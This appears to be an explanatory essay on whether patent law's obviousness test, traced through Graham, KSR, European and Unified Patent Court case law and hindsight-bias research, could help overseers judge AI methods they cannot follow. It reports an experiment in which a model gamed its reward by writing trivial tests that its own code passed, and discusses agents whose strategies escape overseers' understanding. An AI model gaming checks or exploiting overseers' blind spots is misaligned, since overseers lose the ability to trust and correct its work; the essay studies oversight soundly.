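# Patent law's obviousness test as a standard for judging when AI methods exceed their overseers

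## AI oversight, patents and the question that links them

Patent offices and courts refuse to protect an invention unless it is new, useful and beyond what a competent practitioner of the field would have found obvious, given what the public already knew. American courts have applied some version of the obviousness test since 1851, when the Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal. To apply the test, a judge has to estimate what other people of ordinary competence would have thought of.

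People who supervise AI systems may need to make a similar estimate. A system may reach a proof, a chemical process or a program change by a method its supervisors would not have chosen, and sometimes by one they cannot follow. If they cannot follow the method, their approval may mean little, so an agreed way to identify such cases would help them. Patent law has a long-used test that compares a solution with the abilities of competent people, but it is unclear whether the test measures the ability that matters for oversight.

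### What an overseer does

An overseer is a person or panel that approves, grades or rejects what an AI system proposes or does. Examples include a programmer who reviews an AI agent's code and a rater whose scores for a model's answers during training shape how the model later behaves. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* when the system may be more capable than the people checking it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the problem as supervising such systems reliably.

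Overseers can fall behind because an agent works faster than they can review, or because it works outside their expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names both causes, which call for different remedies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before difficulty does. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put AI's share of their new code at 75% or more, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They may be right about code, but a reviewer working outside their own field faces the difficulty immediately, and a comparison with patent law might help with that problem.

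Bodkin and colleagues also call approval without comprehension meaningless, which is too strong as a general rule. Anyone can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how a computer found them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that when a program can verify the desired behaviour in this way, developers can also use the verification as a training signal.

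The check becomes unreliable when it covers only part of what the overseer cares about, or when the system helps create it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the second problem. A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The experimenters rewarded the model for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. An overseer who looked only at whether the code passed the model's own tests would have approved it. To find the fault, the overseer had to look at how the model produced that result.

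For outputs that people cannot easily evaluate, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims for feedback as good as an overseer would give if they understood all the system's reasons for the output and could reflect on the decision without limit. The paper's example is an AI-written contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a second AI trained to find flaws could direct them to a few doubtful lines, which they could judge quickly. Even an overseer who knew all the system's reasons could miss a danger, because a newly designed compound might have destructive properties that nothing in the system predicted.

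Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capabilities and limitations but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, how much they must understand remains vague.

### Three questions about a solution

An overseer who is uneasy about an AI system's solution may have any of three questions in mind:

- Would competent overseers have proposed this method for the problem? If not, it is an *unexpected method*.
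- Can competent overseers see that the method is sound once someone shows and explains it to them? If so, it is a *recognizable method*.
- Can they test the result without following the method that produced it? If so, it is a *checkable result*.

The answers can differ. In 2016 the champion Lee Sedol played a match of the board game Go against the program AlphaGo. In the second game, AlphaGo played an unexpected move, the game's 37th, that baffled top players. They took it for a blunder, and even experts could not recognize it as sound until after the game, when they understood it as brilliant. The result could still be checked, because the rules of Go determine who won regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves.

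Farquhar and colleagues use Go to illustrate a problem that overseers face elsewhere. They imagine a "spotlight" on the strategies that human experts can understand, and AlphaGo showed that a trained system can go outside it. This did no harm in Go, because the score measured exactly what the designers wanted. Where the scoring may be faulty, a high-scoring strategy that experts cannot understand may be a good one that humans never discovered or a bad one that was wrongly rewarded, and overseers cannot count on being able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues propose training a system only towards plans whose value an overseer can foresee, but they acknowledge that the system will then also fail to learn very good strategies that humans cannot understand.

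Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used the air conditioner to illustrate the gap between expecting a method and recognizing it. Someone in the tenth century who was asked how people of the twentieth might cool a house would understand the problem and could make sensible suggestions, such as building somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room. They could not suggest air conditioning, because it exploits physical laws they do not know. Even if they somehow imagined the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, it would not look to them like a way to cool a house. To see why it would work, they would first have to learn how pressure relates to temperature, how electricity can drive a compressor, and a good deal more.

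Yudkowsky calls an agent in the twentieth century's position *strongly uncontainable*. He defines this as an agent that can conceive strategies that run through causal domains its observers cannot currently model, and that has options giving it access to those strategies. It may therefore carry out a high-value solution that the observers would not expect to work, even if they were shown the exact strategy, unless they were also given further background facts. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, says more briefly that the agent knows facts that allow it to form "strategies that we wouldn't be able to recognize in advance as successful".

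Strong uncontainability depends on what observers can recognize "in advance", before they learn the background facts, so a method may qualify and still become recognizable after enough explanation. A tenth-century householder could have felt the cold air from a running air conditioner and confirmed the result without recognizing the method. A patient teacher could, in principle, have explained the missing physics, and the blueprint would then have made sense. Yudkowsky left open whether some of a superintelligent machine's methods would remain incomprehensible to people after any explanation, as an air conditioner would to a chimpanzee.

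He expected the answer to differ by domain. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past ways of exploiting it have often been surprising, so an advanced system might well find methods there that nobody can recognize. Chemists, by contrast, know the rules of their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

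Surprise alone is weak evidence that a system has surpassed its overseers. Arbital points out that a program can be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches parts of a rich domain that people find hard to handle. Its methods would be unexpected but might also be poor.

### What a patent grants, and who decides

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention within the United States, according to the US government's guide *What is a Patent*. The right is temporary, and in return the public learns what the invention is. The term is 20 years from the filing date, according to *Patents*, a page on the same government site. A patent does not give its owner permission to make or sell the invention, which other people's patents or the general law may still prohibit, according to a text from Oklahoma State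 University.

To qualify for a patent, an invention must be useful, new and nonobvious. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says nonobviousness is often the hardest of these to establish. It is judged against the *prior art*, which is everything publicly known in the field before a given date. Under the U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, an applicant cannot get a patent if the invention as a whole "would have been obvious before the effective filing date" to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This *skilled person* is an imaginary person who knows the field's published work and is competent but not a genius. The date keeps the comparison fair, because later knowledge can make almost any invention look easy.

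According to a reviser's note in the U.S. Code (2011), it doesn't matter to patentability whether an invention came from long toil or a flash of genius.

The case for refusing patents on obvious inventions starts from the harm a monopoly does to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), traced this reasoning to Thomas Jefferson, who sat on the first American patent board and disliked monopolies of every kind. In this account, inventors have no natural right to their ideas. Society grants an exclusive right as an inducement "to bring forth new knowledge", and accepts the restriction on everyone else in return. If an ordinary mechanic would have made the improvement anyway, the public gains nothing from the restriction. The Court also stressed, in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), that a patent that merely joins old elements, each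 doing its old job, takes what is already known away from the skilled people who would otherwise use it.

A patent office examiner first decides whether an invention is obvious. In *Graham*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the patent office the main responsibility for screening applications, though the office was then receiving almost 100,000 a year and had a backlog of well over 200,000. A court can still invalidate a granted patent, typically after its owner sues a competitor and the competitor argues that the invention was obvious. The judge ultimately decides whether the patent is valid, which is a question of law, but the decision rests on findings of fact about the prior art and the level of skill in the field. In a jury trial, the jury makes those findings.

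The law presumes that a granted patent is valid. *Supreme Court Decides Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership*, a summary of the 2011 ruling by the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels, explains that a challenger must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence. But the judge may tell jurors that evidence the examiner did not consider can carry more weight.

*KSR* shows why that allowance is sensible, because a reviewer's verdict on what was obvious depends on how much of the prior art the reviewer has seen. The patent covered an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed part of its support. The examiner rejected a broader claim as an obvious combination of two earlier patents, then allowed a narrower one because it required a pivot that stayed in place when the driver adjusted the pedal. He did not have an earlier patent, by an inventor named Asano, that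 disclosed an adjustable pedal with such a pivot. The U.S. Supreme Court had Asano's patent and found the narrower claim obvious.

### Why the analogy attracts, and where it may fail

Patent judges and AI overseers both measure a solution against competent people rather than the best mind available. In *KSR* the U.S. Supreme Court said that the question is what was obvious to a person of ordinary skill, not what was obvious to the inventor. The same standard suits oversight. If a hospital's specialists have to approve an AI system's treatment plan, it does not help them that a brilliant researcher elsewhere, or the system itself, can follow the reasoning. The legal test also does not depend on how an inventor worked, which is useful because overseers often cannot reconstruct how a system arrived at its proposal. Courts have been making these judgements in public, with written reasons, for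 more than a century and a half, so their mistakes are on record.

But the obviousness test concerns what skilled people would have proposed, while an overseer depends more on what skilled people can recognize. Many inventions are unexpected but easy to follow. The patent bargain relies on this, since a patent must teach skilled people to make and use the invention, a requirement called enablement. A panel that flagged every nonobvious AI method would therefore spend much of its time on methods it understood.

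The obviousness test would also miss some bad methods. In the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model wrote tests that were too easy for its code to fail, which any programmer looking for a shortcut would think of. A finding that the method was obvious would have been correct, but it would not have protected the overseer.

The two abilities are still linked, but more weakly. Skilled people who would have proposed a method themselves can normally also tell whether it is sound or a cheat. The methods they cannot assess should therefore mostly be unexpected ones, and a test of obviousness could narrow the search for them. The exception is very long work, such as a contract of several thousand pages, which may be more than lawyers can check even if any competent lawyer would have drafted every clause in it.

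## The skilled person and the obviousness test

Using an obviousness test to narrow the search for AI methods that overseers cannot assess requires first deciding who counts as competent and how much ingenuity competent people have. Patent law decides both by defining a hypothetical practitioner called the skilled person. American and European judges agree on most of what the skilled person knows, but they differ on how much ingenuity to allow.

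### What the skilled person knows

The law presumes that the skilled person has read everything relevant in the field, however obscure and in whatever language. *In re Winslow*, a 1966 American appeal decision, describes an inventor in a workshop with all the relevant earlier documents hanging on the walls. Some of those documents may have been secret at the time, because a patent application can count as prior art from its filing date, but the patent office publishes most applications only 18 months later. *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions* (Durie and Lemley, 2008) concludes that almost by definition no such person could exist.

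A document counts in the obviousness test only if it comes from the invention's own field or is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. Judges can apply this requirement generously. In *In re Bigio* (2004), the majority counted toothbrush designs against a new hairbrush, although a dissenting judge saw no reason why a hairbrush designer would look at them. The invention's field is normally that of the people who make that kind of product. *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) cites a 1967 case about beehive hinges in which the court took the skilled person to be an expert in fasteners, not a beekeeper.

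An AI system's overseer is often in the beekeeper's position. A manager who approves an AI agent's redesign of a database may know exactly what the database is for but very little about how to build one. The manager can judge whether the result is useful but needs a database engineer to judge whether the method is sound.

Patent law presumes that the skilled person has read all the relevant prior art, so a solution can be legally obvious even when real people would not expect it. Suppose an AI system solves a problem by combining ideas from two papers that nobody on the overseeing panel has read. A patent court might well call the solution obvious, but the panel would not have expected it.

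### How much skill, and how much imagination

The skilled person has unlimited reading but limited training. *In re GPAC* (1995), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears American patent appeals, gives five factors for setting the level of skill:

- the type of problems that arise in the field
- earlier solutions to those problems
- the speed at which innovations appear
- the sophistication of the technology
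- the education of the people who work in the field

Not every factor matters in every case. An earlier list, from *Environmental Designs v. Union Oil* (1983), also included the inventor's education. Durie and Lemley warn that this factor can make the test circular. If a court defines the skilled person as someone with the training it took to make the invention, many inventions will look obvious.

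Courts have used the inventor's education to define the skilled person, and this can decide a case. *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007) concerned a patent on treating ear infections with the drug ofloxacin. The trial court took the skilled person to be a general practitioner or paediatrician. The Federal Circuit reversed. It chose a specialist who develops ear treatments, chiefly because the inventors were researchers with advanced degrees, and then found the patent obvious.

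The definition of the skilled person is usually a short list of qualifications and experience. In *KSR*, which concerned an adjustable pedal, the skilled person had a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, and was familiar with pedal control systems for vehicles.

The skilled person's qualifications do not settle how inventive that person is. In *Standard Oil v. American Cyanamid* (1985), the Federal Circuit described the skilled person as someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate, whether by patient research or by extraordinary insight. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court allowed for more inventiveness. It described a person of "ordinary creativity", "not an automaton", who can often fit the teachings of several patents together like the pieces of a puzzle.

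Neither court offered a way to measure ordinary creativity. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen think this is especially difficult in fields such as biotechnology, where most workers have doctorates and might well invent something themselves. No statistic distinguishes the ordinary workers in those fields from the inventors.

### How courts define the skilled person in practice

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen studied how much the skilled person matters in real decisions. They found 7,053 American opinions that mentioned both patents and a skilled person, and trained coders to read a sample of 690, including 367 from appeal courts. Two coders read 200 of the cases separately and agreed about 90% of the time. More than half of the sampled opinions mentioned the skilled person in connection with obviousness.

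They then graded how well courts supported their findings about the skilled person. Of 500 opinions they checked, 318 made at least one such finding. They graded an opinion as shallow if it gave little or no reasoning or evidence, moderate if it gave some, and deep if it argued thoroughly from what the skilled person would know or do. At least 85% of both trial court and appeal opinions were shallow. Only 12% of trial court opinions and 6% of appeal opinions were moderate, and no more than 3% of either were deep. Courts also rarely used the official factors. The one they cited most often, the type of problems in the field, appeared in just over 4% of the cases.

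Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen scored the patents in 580 opinions by how rarely inventors combine the technical fields involved. They found no significant relationship between this score and how much the court said about the skilled person, even though one might expect a court to say more when an invention spans distant fields.

These results show that judges write little about the skilled person, but the skilled person may still influence their decisions. In *KSR*, the parties agreed on the level of skill, so the trial judge had no reason to argue for it at length. Such agreement may be common. Among 101 appeals whose briefs Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen read, the parties disputed the lower court's treatment of the skilled person in only 11. *Daiichi* shows that the choice of skilled person can matter a great deal when parties do dispute it. Still, an organisation that borrowed the test to oversee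 AI could not simply copy the courts' practice, because the written decisions contain few worked examples of how to set a level of competence.

### Inventions made by teams

Courts nearly always imagine the skilled person as one individual, usually with one speciality, but most inventors now work in groups. In *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts*, Traficonte and Armstrong (2024) counted the inventors named on American patents with at least one citation. About a third of these patents had more than one inventor in 1970, compared with 52% in 1990 and 75% in 2020. The share classified in more than one technical category rose from 45% in 2000 to 60% in 2020.

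They argue that this mismatch leads to too many patents. A solution that neither a chemist nor a clinician would have thought of alone may be obvious to them once they talk to each other. If the law compares their solution with what one person would have thought of, a company can win patents for assembling a mixed team, even when the team has not advanced any of its fields.

Some courts have moved in this direction, mostly in cases about medicines. They have described the skilled person as a member of a team, as someone with access to experts, or occasionally as a whole team. In *McCoy v. HEAL Systems* (2021), a case about separating oil from gas in wells, the Federal Circuit accepted a skilled person who could consult experts, because petroleum engineers routinely do. But Traficonte and Armstrong know of no case in which the choice between an individual and a team changed the result.

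Under this proposal, courts would build the team from patent data. A judge would look up the typical number of inventors for the technology and the skills they usually bring, then ask what such a team would find obvious after discussing the problem. For the ear treatment in *Daiichi*, the typical team would have three people. Since 16% of patents in that category also fall under organic chemistry, it might include a chemist as well as medical experts. The standard would be the median team in the field rather than the actual inventors, who may have an unusual background.

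The figures show that teams do most of the inventing, but not how much more a team finds obvious than an individual does, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The argument still seems sound in principle, and it applies to panels that oversee AI systems. A panel whose members discuss a proposal may follow a method that none of them could follow alone. But if each specialist approves only one part, the panel may approve a method that nobody understands as a whole.

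### The Graham inquiries

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court set out the order of work that American courts and examiners still follow:

1. Determine the scope and content of the prior art.
2. Identify the differences between the prior art and the claimed invention.
3. Settle the level of ordinary skill in the field.
4. Decide, against that background, whether the invention as a whole would have been obvious.

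The Court added that evidence such as commercial success or the failure of others might also help. In *KSR* it said judges may take the questions in a different order.

The first three steps collect facts. Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth, for which *Graham* gives no method. The Court's own application of the test does not show one either. The patent covered a clamp that let a plough's shank give way when it struck a rock. After describing the earlier clamps, the Court concluded that a skilled person "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did". Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen point out that it reached this conclusion without referring to such a person's actual technical expertise.

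### Reasons to combine what is already known

Most inventions combine things that already exist, so a court that only checked whether each part was known would reject nearly all of them. From 1961 onwards, American appeal judges developed the *teaching, suggestion or motivation* test, which required a challenger to show a reason to combine the known parts. The reason could come from the prior art, the nature of the problem or the knowledge of a skilled person. The test was meant to protect inventors from hindsight, since the reason had to exist before the invention did. Judges disagreed about whether the reason also had to appear in a document.

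Earlier pedal designs help explain the Supreme Court's objection to the test in *KSR*. The inventor, Engelgau, had claimed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot and a sensor on its support.

| Earlier design | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Asano | An adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, but no sensor |
| Redding | An adjustable pedal whose pivot moves with it |
| The '936 patent | An electronic sensor on a pivot in the pedal assembly |
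| Smith | A sensor on a fixed part of the assembly, to keep its wires from wearing out |
| The '068 patent and Chevrolet trucks from 1994 | Ready-made sensors that can be added to mechanical pedals |
| Rixon | An adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad, whose wires chafed |

The trial judge went through the *Graham* inquiries and found little difference between Asano and the claim, because Asano had everything except the sensor and others had already shown sensors. The judge also found a motivation to combine Asano with a sensor, because the industry was bound to put electronic sensors on adjustable pedals and Smith had explained how to avoid Rixon's chafing.

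The Federal Circuit disagreed. It held that a designer would have had reason to look only at documents about the precise problem Engelgau was trying to solve, making a simpler, smaller and cheaper electronic pedal. Asano's pedal was instead designed to keep the force needed to press it constant. Rixon's had the chafing problem but did not solve it, and Smith's was not adjustable. On this reading, nothing would have led a skilled person to put a sensor on Asano's pedal.

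The Supreme Court thought this made little sense. Designers often use familiar things beyond their original purpose, and any known need in the field can supply a reason to combine them, whether or not the inventor had it in mind. The Court also cautioned against relying too heavily on documents, because in many fields people seldom write about obvious techniques, and market demand may drive design more than the literature does. A strict search for written suggestions would therefore tend to miss the most obvious steps.

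The Court asked whether an ordinary pedal designer, aware of the needs of the field, would have seen a benefit in adding a sensor to Asano's pedal. It concluded that the designer would have, because computer-controlled engines were becoming standard and needed electronic pedals. The designer then had to decide where to put the sensor. The '936 patent taught putting it on the pedal assembly rather than in the engine, and Smith taught putting it on a part that does not move. The most obvious such part was the pivot. A designer who started from Rixon and wanted to stop the chafing would have reached the same design through Smith and then Asano.

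The Court kept the older test, calling the idea behind it a helpful insight, but objected to its use as a rigid formula. The USPTO's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024) shows how far judges have since relaxed it. In *Intel v. Qualcomm* (2021), for example, the Federal Circuit held that a wish to save energy could be a reason to modify an electronic device, even though almost every designer of such devices shares that wish. The reason only has to point to a suitable option, not the best one available.

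### Obvious to try, and the expectation of success

The Federal Circuit had also held that it was irrelevant whether the combination was *obvious to try*. The Supreme Court disagreed for cases where there is a need or market pressure to solve a problem and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. A skilled person then has good reason to try the solutions within their technical grasp, and if one works as anticipated, it is probably a product of ordinary skill.

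Two of the Court's earlier cases show why the word "predictable" matters. In one, an inventor mounted a radiant-heat burner on a paving machine. The combination was obvious because the burner and the paver each did exactly what they had done before. In the other, an inventor named Adams built a battery from magnesium and cuprous chloride, with water in place of the usual acid. The materials were known, but the battery was not obvious because the prior art included warnings about the risks of using electrodes of these types, and the materials worked together in an unexpected way.

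Courts therefore also ask whether a skilled person would have had a *reasonable expectation of success*. This question was central to the appeal in *Amgen v. Sanofi*, a recent European case about antibodies against PCSK9, a protein that reduces the number of receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood. An earlier paper by Lagace and colleagues had reported that PCSK9 could act outside cells, and had suggested that researchers might explore antibodies to block it there. The first court held that making such antibodies was the obvious next step. The appeal court disagreed, as Wolters Kluwer's *More Lessons on Validity before the UPC* explains, because antibodies cannot enter cells, PCSK9 also acts inside them, and nobody knew which route mattered more. A skilled person would have wanted to find that out first, and so could not reasonably have expected the antibodies to lower cholesterol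 enough to treat patients.

The appeal court took its definition of a reasonable expectation of success from an older European Patent Office decision about hepatitis B. Skilled people have this expectation if they can rationally predict, from the facts known before a project starts, that it will succeed within an acceptable time. Merely hoping for success is not enough. Such predictions are harder in less explored fields, but a strong pointer towards the solution lowers the confidence required.

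This part of the law is closer to an overseer's problem than the rest of the obviousness test. The antibodies were hardly an unexpected method, since the idea was already in print, but skilled people could not tell whether they would work. An overseer who has to approve an AI system's plan before anyone carries it out must make the same kind of prediction.

### The European approach

European patent law calls the requirement *inventive step*. Article 56 of the European Patent Convention, as DLA Piper's *UPC Court of Appeal provides guidance on assessing ‘inventive step’* (2026) quotes it, requires that an invention be "not obvious to a person skilled in the art", in light of what was already known. The European Patent Office (EPO), which examines and grants patents for most of Europe, applies this in three steps, known together as the *problem-solution approach*:

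1. Choose the closest prior art, which is usually a single document with a similar purpose and many of the same features.
2. Identify how the invention differs from it and what technical effect the difference has. The *objective technical problem* is how to achieve that effect.
3. Ask whether a skilled person who started from the closest prior art and wanted to solve that problem would have arrived at the invention.

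If the invention achieves something the closest prior art did not, the challenger normally needs evidence in the prior art that this kind of change would achieve it. If the invention does no better than earlier solutions, the problem is only to find an alternative to them, and that alternative may or may not be obvious.

The third step depends on the difference between *could* and *would*, which the EPO has used since a 1984 decision. Given enough parts and time, a skilled person could have made almost any combination, so the examiner has to find a reason why that person would have made this one. For instance, a pedal designer could have mounted a sensor on the steering column but had no reason to.

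If the EPO had examined Engelgau's pedal and taken Asano as the closest prior art, the difference would have been the sensor on the support, which lets the pedal work with a computer-controlled engine. The problem would have been how to adapt Asano's pedal to such engines, because asking how to attach a sensor to a fixed pivot would give away the answer. A skilled person could have added a sensor in many places, but Smith gave a reason to choose a fixed part, and the '936 patent and the Chevrolet trucks both used the pivot, so a skilled person probably would have put the sensor on the pivot. The claim would have failed, as it did in the United States.

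Rixon is a harder starting point. It already had a sensor, so the problem would be how to stop the wires from chafing. The designer would learn from Smith to move the sensor to a fixed part, but would still need Asano for an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot. That makes three documents, one more than on the other route, and Engelgau's lawyers could have argued that nobody would have combined them. The Supreme Court accepted both routes without much hesitation. At the EPO, the choice between them would probably have been a large part of the dispute.

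### The Unified Patent Court

Since 2023, a group of European Union countries has also shared a Unified Patent Court (UPC), which can invalidate patents granted by the EPO. Its lower courts at first disagreed about whether to follow the problem-solution approach strictly. On 25 November 2025, the UPC's Court of Appeal settled on its own test in *Amgen v. Sanofi* and *Meril v. Edwards*.

The new test changes the order of the steps. According to Wolters Kluwer, the judges first establish the objective problem by asking what the invention as a whole adds to what was known. They then choose a realistic starting point, of which there may be more than one. Finally, they ask whether a skilled person would have taken the next step towards the invention, either because something pointed that way or as a matter of routine. The court kept the distinction between what a skilled person could have done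 and what they would have done. It also described a skilled person with "no inventive skills and no imagination", who is much closer to the automaton that the American Supreme Court rejected.

Later decisions have filled in some details:

- In December 2025, the Court of Appeal applied the rule that the problem must not contain pointers to the solution. According to IPPT's *VMR Products v NJOY* (2025), the problem in a case about electronic cigarettes was how to make it easier to check the status of the inserted cartridge. VMR had wanted to define it as checking the battery's electrical contacts.
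- In February 2026, a first-instance division warned against picking one example out of an earlier document just because it comes closest to the invention. That choice may already rely on hindsight, according to Wolters Kluwer's *TCL EUROPE SAS v. Corning Incorporated, UPC*.
- In April 2026, in a dispute about a roof ventilation pipe, the UPC held that the starting point must relate closely to the problem the invention is trying to solve, as Preiss (2026), in *UPC sharpens inventive-step approach in ventilation patent dispute*, reported.
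- Later that month, the Court of Appeal endorsed the EPO's approach for inventions that run on computers, according to Mondaq's *UPC Court of Appeal endorses EPO approach to inventive step*. These need a non-obvious technical solution to a technical problem.

The ventilation ruling is hard to reconcile with *KSR*, in which the American Supreme Court rejected the assumption that designers look only at things made to solve the same problem. Engelgau's patent described its pedal as cheaper, with fewer parts and easier to fit into a vehicle. If the UPC defined the objective problem as how to provide such a pedal, the patent's owner could argue that Asano's bulky and expensive pedal was not a realistic starting point. A broader problem, such as how to provide an adjustable pedal for electronic engines, would make Asano an easy choice. Whether the pedal was judged obvious could therefore depend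 on how the judges worded the problem.

Patent judges have to reconstruct, years later and with the solution in front of them, the problem an invention solved, whereas the people who give an AI system a task usually write it down beforehand. A panel of overseers could therefore judge the system's method against the original instructions, without guessing what problem the system was solving. The panel would lose this advantage if it relied on the system's own account of the problem.

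### Is the standard too vague?

Many lawyers complain that nobody can predict what a court will find obvious. Durie and Lemley write that the question has an "I know it when I see it" quality. Oppenheimer reports in *The Artificial Intelligence Solution to the Patent Obviousness Problem* that obviousness was the ground for 39% of the American patent office's rejections of claims in the year to February 2024, more than any other ground. He argues that the uncertainty harms inventors because the office usually publishes an application before deciding on it, so an inventor may give up a trade secret and get no patent in return. Oppenheimer also cites the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who blames the vague standard for rewarding mundane work and leaving real innovators to cross a "patent minefield".

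*KSR* itself supports the complaint. The trial court found the pedal obvious, the Federal Circuit thought the question needed a trial, and the Supreme Court found the answer clear enough to decide without one. The Supreme Court's appeal to common sense may also have made outcomes harder to predict. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen cite a count in which the share of obviousness decisions relying on common sense rose from 3% before *KSR* to about 20% afterwards.

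One reply is that judges and examiners have to give reasons. The Supreme Court said in *KSR* that they should make their analysis explicit, and the USPTO lists later decisions that enforce this. In *Mintz v. Dietz & Watson* (2012), the Federal Circuit held that merely reciting the words "common sense" adds nothing. A duty to give reasons makes a bad decision easier to find and correct, but it does not settle how to decide a close case. Judges may not have changed their habits much. In the five years after *KSR*, they mentioned the skilled person 1.68 times per thousand words, up about 16% from 1.45 in the five years before, and a count of mentions is only a rough measure of careful reasoning.

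Another reply is that firmer rules would be worse. The Federal Circuit's strict test was easier to apply, but Durie and Lemley think it led to several results that defied common sense, including its decision on the pedal. European experience also suggests that more structure does not remove disagreement. The UPC's Court of Appeal has said that the various European approaches generally lead to the same conclusion when properly applied. As Wolters Kluwer objects, this leaves open who decides what counts as proper. In *Amgen*, two levels of the same court read the same paper and reached opposite conclusions. Cossu argues in *Inventive step at the UPC* that the new test may make European decisions less predictable and more open to hindsight.

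Appeal statistics look more reassuring, but the low reversal rates may reflect restraint more than agreement with trial judges. In the cases that Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen studied, appeal courts overturned factual findings about the skilled person 4.5% of the time and findings about what that person would do 16% of the time. The average for other patent issues, excluding claim interpretation, was 18%. Appeal courts give trial judges a good deal of latitude on questions of fact, and the parties rarely appeal these findings.

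Critics also disagree about how to repair the standard. Durie and Lemley want courts to ask what real scientists in the field knew and would have done, and to drop the fiction that those scientists had read everything. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen would keep the skilled person partly artificial and design a different version for each purpose in patent law. The skilled person would be a researcher when courts judge obviousness, and a user of the invention when they judge whether a patent teaches enough.

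The realistic version is the better choice for AI oversight. Patent law has policy reasons for an idealised reader, such as encouraging inventors to search the literature, but an overseer's approval is worth something only if actual people can judge the method. Realism would also make the test less vague. A court has to imagine what skilled people would have done years ago, but an organisation can give several of them the same task as the AI system and see what they propose. Some cases would still be close, though the disagreement would be visible.

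### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with competence more directly, because it sets requirements for the people who oversee AI systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Article 14 requires that these people be able to understand the system, interpret its output correctly, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

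Neither article fixes a level of competence, whether by degree, length of experience or comparison with an ordinary practitioner of the field. The competence "necessary" presumably depends on the system and its use. That is sensible for a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, but it leaves each organisation to set its own standard. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This gives some protection against one person's carelessness, but the Act does not specify how much either of them must know.

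These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The factors from *GPAC* could help an organisation decide what "necessary" means in the meantime. A hospital could ask what problems its diagnostic system handles, how sophisticated and fast-changing the methods are, and what training people who do this work normally have. It could then write down minimum qualifications for its overseers, much as the court in *KSR* did for pedal designers. Without a written minimum, it is hard to say whose abilities a method would have to exceed, though having one would not prove that the hospital's overseers can follow the system's methods.

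## Hindsight bias in judging what was obvious

A judge who has decided the skilled person's level of skill must still estimate what that person would have thought of, and nearly always does so after seeing the invention. An overseer who reads an AI system's answer and then asks whether competent people would have proposed it is in the same position. *Hindsight bias* can distort both judgements. Giroux, Coburn and colleagues define it in *Hindsight bias and law* as the tendency, once one knows an outcome, to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

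Judges noticed hindsight bias long before psychologists measured it. In 1897, an American appeal court upheld a patent on a sewing machine improvement while remarking that it "seems now to have been a very simple thing" (quoted in Lunney and Johnson, *Not So Obvious after All*, 2012). In *Mintz v. Dietz & Watson* (2012), the Federal Circuit wrote that once the problem and the solution appear together, "the advance seems self evident" (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2016).

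Knowing about the bias does not always prevent it. In *Graham v. John Deere*, the case about the plough clamp, the Supreme Court warned against hindsight and, as Lunney and Johnson read it, used hindsight in the same opinion. When Graham made his invention, nobody knew all the reasons it worked better than earlier clamps. His lawyer later argued that it let the plough's shank flex along its whole length. The Court accepted this as fact and reasoned that a skilled person who knew it would immediately have arranged the parts as Graham did, but a skilled person of the time might not have known it.

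### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, reports the classic measurements of hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of them.

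In one version, students who read the passage without an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average and a Gurkha victory 21%. Students who read that the British had won gave that outcome 57%, and students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every comparison, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

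False reports had the same effect as true ones, so an overseer who believes an AI system's wrong answer could find it just as foreseeable as a right one.

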